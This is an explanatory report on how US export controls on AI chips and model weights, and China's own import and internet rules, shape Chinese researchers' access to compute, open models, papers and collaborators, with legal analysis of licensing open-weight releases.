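# How far export controls isolate Chinese AI researchers: open models, conferences and computing power

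## What the United States restricts, and whom it affects

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the advanced chips that companies and universities use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, with China as the main target. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes the purpose as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can get for building the most capable models, for military or civilian use.

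The controls fall mainly on hardware. A researcher in Beijing whose employer cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can still read a paper that a Californian laboratory posted the night before, and can often download a Western model and modify it. Other US rules, on sanctions, visas and research funding, reach contacts that the chip controls leave alone, and companies and the Chinese government add restrictions of their own. How isolated Chinese researchers are therefore depends on the kind of contact and on who employs them. (US government documents since September 2026 often use "super intelligence" where others say AI. The change is one of vocabulary and implies nothing about how capable a system is.)

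### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on civilian goods with military uses. These controls, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover shipments from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, Commerce alone is responsible for investigating violations and enforcing the rules.

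Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS gives controlled goods a classification code; the main one for advanced AI chips is 3A090. It also groups countries, and places China, which includes Hong Kong for export-control purposes, in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The end user or end use can create a licence requirement even when the item and destination alone would not. For example, a US-made laboratory instrument that can go to a Shanghai hospital without a licence can need one if the buyer is a university on a restricted list, or if the seller knows that it will be used in a weapons programme. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring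 warning signs.

Exports that require a licence can still be approved, but the chance of approval depends heavily on the policy under which BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses by default unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, which rarely happened for AI chips bound for China. Under "case-by-case review", BIS has no default answer.

The rules also cover chips manufactured entirely abroad. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, but under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over many goods that foreign plants produce with US technology or software.

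### The Entity List and the SDN list

People discussing Chinese AI often confuse two US blacklists. BIS keeps one of them, the Entity List, which names organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. For many of these organisations, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, not only advanced chips. A listing does not generally forbid Americans to talk to the organisation, pay it, hire its staff or read its papers.

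The Treasury keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN list, which has a far broader effect than the Entity List. Americans must freeze any property of a listed party that they hold, and may do almost no business with that party, including services. Being on the Entity List does not put an organisation on the SDN list.

BIS has added several well-known Chinese AI organisations to the Entity List. It listed the telecoms and chip company Huawei in May 2019, then the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and the speech-technology company iFlytek in October 2019. Zhipu, a start-up that builds large language models, followed in January 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory, in March 2025. Among universities, BIS listed Beihang University in 2001, the National University of Defense Technology in 2015 and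 the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2020. BIS revises the list several times a year, so some of these organisations may no longer be on it.

In January 2025 the Treasury added Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, to the SDN list over its part in a hacking campaign. The Treasury also has narrower lists, and in December 2021 it put SenseTime on one that bars Americans from trading in a company's securities but does not block its property or forbid other dealings. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", to which it added Tencent in January 2025. Being on a US list does not always carry the same restrictions, and Tencent later received US permission to buy advanced Nvidia chips despite its listing.

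In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations, then suspended the change in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The suspension was due to last until 9 November 2026, so anyone who deals with a listed organisation's subsidiary has to check which rules have applied since then.

### Models, training compute and the speed of a chip

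A language model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while developers of closed models keep them and offer access only through their own services or chosen partners, which lets them cut users off.

Training takes computing power, or compute, which researchers count in FLOP: single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about

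6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparison, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In practice, a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would finish the job in about 18 days, and one thousand in about six months. Models such as the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek releases have already been trained, so a laboratory that downloads their weights does not have to repeat this computation.

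US rules measure chip speed by total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each such step counts as two operations, hence the 2, so TPP is simply trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 at 16 bits this gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, and the answer is the same. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros. BIS does not count those.)

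H100-equivalents measure a mixed stock of chips by the number of H100s with the same computing power. The table uses Nvidia's specifications to give the H100-equivalents of the chips that matter most in the history of the controls.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 1 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 1 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | 0.15 |
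| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 1 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | 2.3 |

The last column counts only arithmetic and ignores how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory or exchange data with other chips. The H20 does less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic but reads its memory faster, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model can answer questions. Seven H20s are a poor substitute for one H100 in training a large model because they require extra machines and cabling, but for running a model, a single H20 is worth much more than 0.15 of an H100.

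### The chip controls from 2022 to January 2026

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the speed measure BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China that kept the full arithmetic speed but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second, below the second threshold. From its release in March 2023 until that autumn, Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

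BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the new rules kept the China-wide licensing of 2022 and tightened it from 17 November. BIS stopped testing the speed of the link between chips, so the H800 now needed a licence, and added a measure of speed per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just below 2,400, where one of the lower tiers of control begins.

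In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip. A month later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that would also have controlled some model weights, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for exporting Nvidia's H20 chip to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, treats the requirement as leverage in the tariff dispute between the two countries. The government also had a technical reason, since its letter to Nvidia singled out the H20's memory and interconnect bandwidth, which the TPP limits did not restrict. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the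 AI Chip Ban on China*.

In December 2025, the US government made a much larger concession than restoring the H20 when it said it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has over 40% more memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave the decision legal effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

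The exporter has to satisfy a long set of conditions:

- The model must already be on sale in the United States, which shuts out designs made for China alone, such as the H800 and H20 were.
- Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment, on US soil.
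- The buyer must screen its own customers so that no barred organisation uses the chips over a network, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places.

Because of the testing condition, chips from Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China, which exposes them to a 25% tariff. President Trump announced the tariff the day before the rule took effect, and Morgan Lewis connects it with an earlier demand for a quarter of the sales revenue.

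The relaxation covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, and BIS issued further guidance on this point in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS expected only about 100 additional licence applications a year.

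### What reached China

Chinese buyers needed permission from Beijing as well as Washington. Beijing controls chip imports because it wants Chinese companies to support domestic chipmakers. In late January 2026 it seemed willing to allow large purchases. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reported that Beijing had approved ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. By May the US had cleared about ten companies. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* names JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn alongside those three, and adds that Nvidia had not yet delivered any of the chips.

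Deliveries began in the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each, though the US allowed them up to 100,000 each; Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* story, says that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland and told them they could send it to Hong Kong. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Those chips are already in China under US law, but not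 under Chinese customs rules.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. She said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

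These figures do not fit together well. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had all come from that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, Nvidia would have earned $4,000 for each, a small fraction of any plausible price. At an assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. That is compatible with a handful of companies holding 10,000 each, plus some stock. But it leaves most of the chips in Hong Kong unexplained, and Kessler's testimony makes large licensed shipments before mid-July unlikely. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and may be too high, or many of the chips may have arrived by other routes. The evidence for deliveries to the mainland is stronger, since separate reports in August and November agree on the order of magnitude.

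Ten thousand H200s are enough for serious research and could complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run described above in under three weeks, but they are a tenth of what Washington had allowed ByteDance or Tencent. Through most of 2026, Beijing restricted these companies' access to H200s more tightly than Washington did. US controls remained the limit on Blackwell chips, and street prices reflect this. In its report on the Hong Kong stockpile, AsiaOne cites offers of more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server in late October, compared with more than 6 million for a server with eight H200s. The H200 server's price had itself roughly tripled in a year.

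Chinese companies continue to order chips that fall below the licensing thresholds. The same report says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules.

### Who feels the controls

The largest company laboratories have the most to lose because they train the biggest models, but they also have the best access to exceptions. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent appear in nearly every report of an American or Chinese approval. In July, Chinese officials also told the model developer DeepSeek that it could get permission for a limited number of H200s for training, while pressing companies to run models on Chinese processors.

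Start-ups have less bargaining power with either government. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, observes that smaller companies with less urgent computing needs are turning towards domestic chips. Many can also rent computing power. Under the January rule, a start-up may use H200s in a large Chinese company's data centre if it passes customer screening, unless it is on the Entity List. Zhipu's listing therefore affects its access to rented American hardware inside China as well as its purchases.

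Universities buy on a much smaller scale. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result of 21 October that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. Two cards are enough to run or adapt a mid-sized open model but far too few to train a large one from scratch. The purchase suggests that small numbers of the chips reach academic groups, though at a price that would strain most research budgets.

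The hardware restrictions on institutes with military ties are meant to be nearly complete. Besides the Entity List, BIS has a Military End-User List, and the January rule bars organisations on either list from buying the newly eligible chips or using them remotely. Some of these institutes are universities with large civilian departments, so a computer-vision student at Beihang faces hardware restrictions that a student at an unlisted university across town does not.

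### Five channels

A researcher can lose touch with the rest of the field in several ways, and a different set of rules governs each.

| Channel | What it provides | Main source of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Methods and results | Very little: publication takes most information outside the EAR |
| Models | Weights to download, or use of a closed model through a service | For open weights, little; for closed models, mostly the developers' own policies |
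| Meetings | Conferences, visits, informal exchange | Visas, sanctions law, organisers' policies |
| Collaborators | Joint projects, jobs, shared code | Funding conditions, visas, and the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export |
| Chips | Compute, owned or rented | BIS licences, the Entity List, Beijing's import approvals and, since November 2026, a US rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies |

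Open models and published research can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. An open-weight model gives a laboratory the result of a training run too large for it to carry out itself, and a detailed paper can save months of failed experiments that would have used scarce chips. But a team that has read every paper on a training method still needs compute to find out whether the method works at the scale it cares about.

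## Why published papers and open models fall outside the controls

US export controls excluded published information before modern AI existed. In 1985 President Reagan signed NSDD-189, a directive to keep the results of basic research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify anything that had to be secret. BIS last rewrote the main definitions in 2016, when few people outside the field had heard of model weights. Officials drafted the test for published information with papers, blueprints and source code in mind, and lawyers now apply it to weights.

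### The legal test

Most of the test is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which is Part 734 of the EAR. Someone in the United States who wants to share AI work with a Chinese colleague has to ask:

1. Do the EAR cover this kind of item?
2. Is it published, or on its way to publication?
3. Does it come from fundamental research?
4. Would sharing it count as an export?
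5. Does that export need a licence?

If the item is published or comes from fundamental research, the EAR do not apply to it and the remaining questions fall away.

The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", which means roughly the knowledge needed to develop, produce or use a product. An item can be covered without needing a licence. Covered items that are not on BIS's control list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to China without a licence unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted.

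Information counts as published once the public can obtain it and is free to pass it on. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the definition, lists subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, unlimited distribution at open conferences and posting on public websites. The definition also covers an unpublished manuscript sent to a foreign co-author, a journal's reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, provided the author intends it to become public if it is accepted.

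BIS still controls two kinds of material after publication. One is encryption software, unless it meets extra conditions, and the other is files posted online that allow a machine tool to make a firearm. Neither exception covers AI models, but both are relevant to the argument over open weights because BIS has already found ways to regulate material that anyone can download.

Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published in the field, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Both university and company research can qualify. Research still qualifies if a sponsor briefly reviews the results to protect a patent or remove its confidential data, but not if a decision is made to keep the results proprietary. The exclusion from export controls covers only the results of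 the research. If a chip company lends a university unpublished design data under a confidentiality agreement, the data remain controlled even though the resulting paper is not.

A separate exclusion covers teaching. A Chinese student at an American university can attend any machine-learning course in the catalogue, including its laboratory sessions, without triggering export controls.

US export controls cover not only shipments abroad but also "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Discussing the technology or showing it on a screen can count as a release. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule doesn't apply to US green card holders, so a chip company may need a license to share controlled technology with one engineer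 who has a Chinese passport but not with another. The rule changes little for AI researchers who work with published methods. It affects people in chip design far more, because much of the technology they use is unpublished and on the control list.

### Four cases

The easiest case is a paper on arXiv, the public site where AI researchers post much of their work. Posting it there publishes it. A reader at Beihang University can download it although Beihang is on the Entity List, because the list restricts only items that are subject to the EAR and the paper is not one. However, the exclusion extends only to what the authors put in. The code they did not release, the recipe for mixing the training data and the runs that failed all remain unpublished. (Sanctions law has its own rules on publishing and peer review, which do not follow the EAR's definition.)

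An open-weight model on a public site such as Hugging Face also falls outside the controls if anyone may download it and pass it on. The developer needs no licence to share it with anyone in any country, however much compute went into it. Releases are less clear-cut when developers attach conditions of use or require registration, as many do. Registration probably makes no difference if everyone is accepted. A developer that chooses the recipients, or forbids them to share the weights, has a much weaker claim to have published the model. Meta released its first Llama model this way in February 2023, to researchers who applied, until someone leaked it.

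Suppose a researcher in California sends unpublished weights to a colleague in Beijing. Sharing the weights with one person does not publish them, and sending them abroad is plainly an export. If the sender belongs to a university group that is free to release the model and intends to, the fundamental-research exclusion probably applies. If the sender works for a company that intends to keep the model private, the weights are subject to the EAR.

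Even then a licence may not be necessary. In November 2026 BIS removed the only entry for AI model weights from its control list, and the weights of an ordinary language model now presumably count as EAR99. Whether exporting them requires a licence therefore depends on the recipient and the use, such as a listed organisation or a weapons programme. BIS can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence, as it did in June 2026 for two models made by the American laboratory Anthropic. Otherwise, the main obstacle to sending a frontier model's weights to an unlisted company in Beijing is that the developer wants to keep a valuable secret, which trade-secret law protects.

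Private technical help to a listed university is the hardest case to police. An American engineer might spend a week on video calls with a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology whose training run keeps failing. The engineer can explain textbooks and published papers without transferring anything controlled, but describing an employer's unpublished method is an export of technology. If the university's Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR, the engineer would need a licence even for EAR99 technology. An experienced engineer may find it hard to separate what they learned from papers from what they learned on the job.

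Even when no controlled item is involved, the EAR restrict certain activities of Americans anywhere in the world, such as work connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, and some military-intelligence users. Helping an institute with defence contracts solve a problem in training a model could fall under these provisions if the American knows what the model is for.

The restrictions on a listed university do not currently extend automatically to companies it owns. The affiliates rule would extend them to any company in which the university holds at least a half share, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

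Enforcement is weak wherever the export consists of knowledge. The National Security Policy Center's *Beyond Export Controls* notes that catch-all provisions in theory require a licence for model-training software when the exporter knows of a potential military use, but says that code and changes in a model's weights make it nearly impossible to prove what the exporter knew. It is just as hard to prove when someone gives technical help by phone. Employers' confidentiality agreements and the fear of prosecution probably deter more of this help than BIS detects.

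The exemption thus gives Chinese researchers access to whatever Western laboratories decide to publish, so it becomes less useful when those laboratories publish less, even if the law stays the same. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, training data or compute, so American researchers outside the company learned no more from it than Chinese researchers did.

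### The attempt to control weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued only one general rule on model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It appeared a week before President Biden left office. Alongside a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, the rule created a control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size would take ten thousand H100s almost ten months at 40% of their peak speed.

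BIS chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, or outsiders can reconstruct them, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily. A thief who stole the weights once could copy the file and send it anywhere.

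The rule used training compute as a stand-in for capability, though BIS acknowledged that a better measure might emerge. BIS set the limit at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

Above the limit, BIS would normally have refused a licence. It made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied and partner countries and territories, if they met security conditions, but even they could not send the weights to China. The rule did not affect the use of a model through an application or over the internet. It also did not affect most Chinese staff, because the licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by companies based in the United States or the 18 others. A Chinese citizen at a Californian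 laboratory, for example, could have kept working with its weights.

The rule exempted published weights. According to BIS, no open-weight model was then known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. BIS also thought openness let small research groups study the safety of models, small firms build products such as translation tools, and governments examine the risks for themselves. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

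Two further provisions exempted work based on open models from the control. One allowed a developer to take published weights and train them further in private, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. Meta had reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model at the time. A company could therefore have trained that model further with more than half as much compute as Meta had used, and kept the result secret, without coming under the control.

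The other provision exempted closed models that were no better than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was free to download. *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the training threshold for control could "float upwards" as developers released stronger open models. If the best open model had been as capable as one that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, closed models trained with up to that many operations would have been exempt, and the allowance for further training would have risen to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers could use government guidance to judge for themselves whether a model qualified, or ask BIS for a ruling.

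The definition of "published" does not depend on the developer's nationality, so a Chinese release would have raised the limit as much as an American one. A laboratory in Hangzhou could have relaxed US controls on American companies by publishing the weights of a strong enough model. Under the rule, the US also claimed jurisdiction over closed weights that foreign developers produced on controlled chips made with US technology. On paper, this covered Chinese laboratories that trained models above the limit on Nvidia hardware, and publishing the weights was the simplest way to avoid the control.

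None of this was ever put into practice, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS also promised a replacement. The rule's status was odd for the next 18 months. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce treated it as gone. It also concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. In August 2026 the official text of the EAR still contained the provision on foreign-made weights.

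The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 and most of the licence exceptions but kept some of the rule's chip provisions. BIS did not replace ECCN 4E091 with another entry for model weights.

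### Should open releases need a licence?

Removing 4E091 has not settled whether the government should control open releases in future. In autumn 2026 the legal magazine Lawfare published three articles on the question, each about a different difficulty.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) notes that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, so an export control that begins at that point is useless. Khawam still thinks export controls can reduce the risks if they act at the right chokepoints before publication. For instance, a government can restrict the chips for a training run or examine a finished model while its weights are still on the developer's servers.

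The best argument on both sides is that a released model cannot be recalled. Supporters of licensing conclude that the government must decide before release. An article in Tech Policy Press goes further than Khawam and argues that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective without a ban on models that fail them, including open-weight models. Opponents reply that a US ban would bind only people who obey the law. The same article quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects bad actors abroad to download the weights anyway. It compares this reasoning to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

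Peng's objection is strong against a ban on models that are already out, but much weaker against a review before release, because nobody can download a model that was never published. A US review cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a comparable model, however, so its value depends on how far the best American open model is ahead of the best foreign one. Withholding a model with a large lead would deny a capability to everyone outside the company for some time, but the review would only add delay if there were no lead.

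An article in Just Security, a forum on national security law, predicts that export controls on open models would not fully stop their spread and would hurt American innovation and influence. It proposes that developers and policymakers choose how to release each model according to its risks, instead of trying to stop particular people from reading public information. This resembles Khawam's position in that both concern decisions made before publication, but they differ over whether those decisions should involve a government licence.

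*Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether it could be implemented, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers. A ban would pose considerable practical problems. A regulator would have to define which models are dangerous, and such a definition can soon need adjusting, as the Diffusion Rule's compute limit shows. The regulator would also have to deal with websites that host copies and with modified versions made by others.

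Sovereignty matters because a government that runs an open model on its own machines does not have to worry that a foreign company, or that company's government, will cut it off. The order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave governments a concrete example of this risk. According to another article in Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for free download the next day and advertised it as available regardless of borders, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Large models take much longer than a few days to train, so the order is very unlikely to have caused these releases, but they illustrate how many suppliers an American licensing scheme would leave untouched. Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu, which is on the Entity List. The listing limits what Zhipu can buy but does not stop it from giving its models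 away.

Industry has mostly defended openness on commercial grounds. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights create competition among chips, cloud services and applications as well as among model developers, and protect customers from depending on one supplier. Microsoft sells cloud computing to companies that run such models, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its argument about competition may still be right, but it does not address the concern that a model could help someone build a weapon.

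Whether the US government can require a licence to publish model weights could depend on the First Amendment, whatever the policy arguments. The amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. A licence requirement would be a prior restraint if weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

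The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required licences to post encryption source code online, and academics sued. A panel of the federal appeals court in California held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, although the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

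Weights fit this reasoning less well, because a programmer can learn from reading source code but nobody learns much from reading a hundred billion numbers. But weights are also the result of a scientific experiment, and researchers publish them so that others can check and extend the work. A court could also take the middle course of *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The judges in that case accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but allowed the government to restrict it for what it did when someone ran it.

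If courts decide that weights are speech, a licensing system could still survive with safeguards. The Supreme Court set out the main ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and go to court to defend a refusal, and the court must rule promptly. Ordinary export licensing offers none of these safeguards, and applicants can wait months. If officials followed Vagle's advice to include protections from the start, they would not have to wait for the courts to classify weights before designing a system that could withstand a challenge.

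BIS would also have to change its own regulations, since they currently count open weights as published. The obvious way would be to add a third exception, alongside the ones for encryption and firearm files. The encryption exception has become much milder since the lawsuits. In January 2000 the government dropped the licence requirement for most publicly available encryption source code and asked developers only to tell it where they had posted the code.

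## How Chinese researchers use Western open models, and how much they still need them

### From release to use

US export law lets a researcher in Beijing download any published American model, but China's own internet controls make this harder. Most Western developers post their weights on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. Chinese filters began blocking it on the mainland in 2023, and the block was still in place in 2025 and probably remains. Researchers get around it with a virtual private network, or they change one setting in Hugging Face's download program to fetch the files from a mirror, an unofficial copy that mainland users can reach.

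Many Chinese researchers can download well-known Western models from ModelScope, a Chinese site that Alibaba opened in November 2022 and that also carries Chinese models. Meta put its Llama models behind a form that asked for the applicant's country and employer, and some Chinese users complained that Meta refused them. They could get the same files from ModelScope, where someone else had uploaded them.

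Licences differ in how much they allow. Llama's was free for research and for most businesses, but the largest internet companies needed Meta's permission, and a separate policy forbade military use. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose. An American company has little hope of enforcing either licence against a Chinese army institute.

Researchers seldom use a downloaded model exactly as they find it. Most fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, perhaps medical questions in Chinese. Updating every weight takes a great deal of memory because the training program has to store several extra numbers for each one. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 480 gigabytes for a model with 30 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, avoids most of this by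 freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces W with

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the correction contains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers. W contains 16.8 million, so LoRA trains less than 1% as many. The two H200 cards that a Chinese university bought in October 2026 have 282 gigabytes of memory between them, too little to fine-tune a 30-billion-weight model in full but plenty for LoRA.

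Fine-tuning can improve a model considerably. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions that others derived from them. In every size class, the best derived versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on standard tests, and the gains were largest for small models. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefits of fine-tuning, because the best result from several hundred attempts is partly due to luck and some developers train on questions that resemble the tests.

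### The software underneath

Chinese researchers also depend on Western software to train and run models. PyTorch, which Meta developed and handed to an independent foundation in 2022, lets a researcher describe a model in Python and calculates how to change each weight during training. To run on Nvidia chips, PyTorch uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which includes libraries for common calculations and for passing data between chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) explains that developers tuned PyTorch and other popular tools heavily for CUDA, so switching from Nvidia chips means giving up years of work.

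Chinese researchers are unlikely to lose PyTorch, because its source code is public and anyone with a copy can keep using and changing it. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation as a paying member in 2023, despite being on the Entity List. CUDA is free to download, but it is proprietary and built for Nvidia's chips. A laboratory that cannot get enough Nvidia hardware and switches to Huawei's Ascend processors therefore has to replace CUDA too, even though US rules did not cut off access to the software.

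Replacements exist at each level. Huawei has its own library for communication between chips, and Hugging Face describes TileLang and FlagGems as open-source alternatives to parts of Nvidia's software. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote FlagGems in Triton, a programming language that OpenAI released, so this substitute still relies on Western open code. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model could run on Ascend and Cambricon chips from the day it was released in September 2025.

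Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one on them. Hugging Face gives only modest examples of training. Baidu continued training an existing model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. In late 2025, it was still hard to train a large model from scratch without CUDA.

### When Chinese developers relied on Llama

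Chinese developers relied on Western open models most heavily in 2023. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, trace this to the US chip controls of October 2022 and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT the following month. Chinese companies had to catch up with ChatGPT just as the best chips became hard to buy, and the leaked weights of Meta's Llama gave them a model to build on.

Some groups adapted Llama's weights directly. The original model handled Chinese badly, partly because its vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces contained few Chinese characters, so it often split a single character into several pieces. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project added about 20,000 Chinese pieces to the vocabulary and then continued training the model on Chinese text. This took far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

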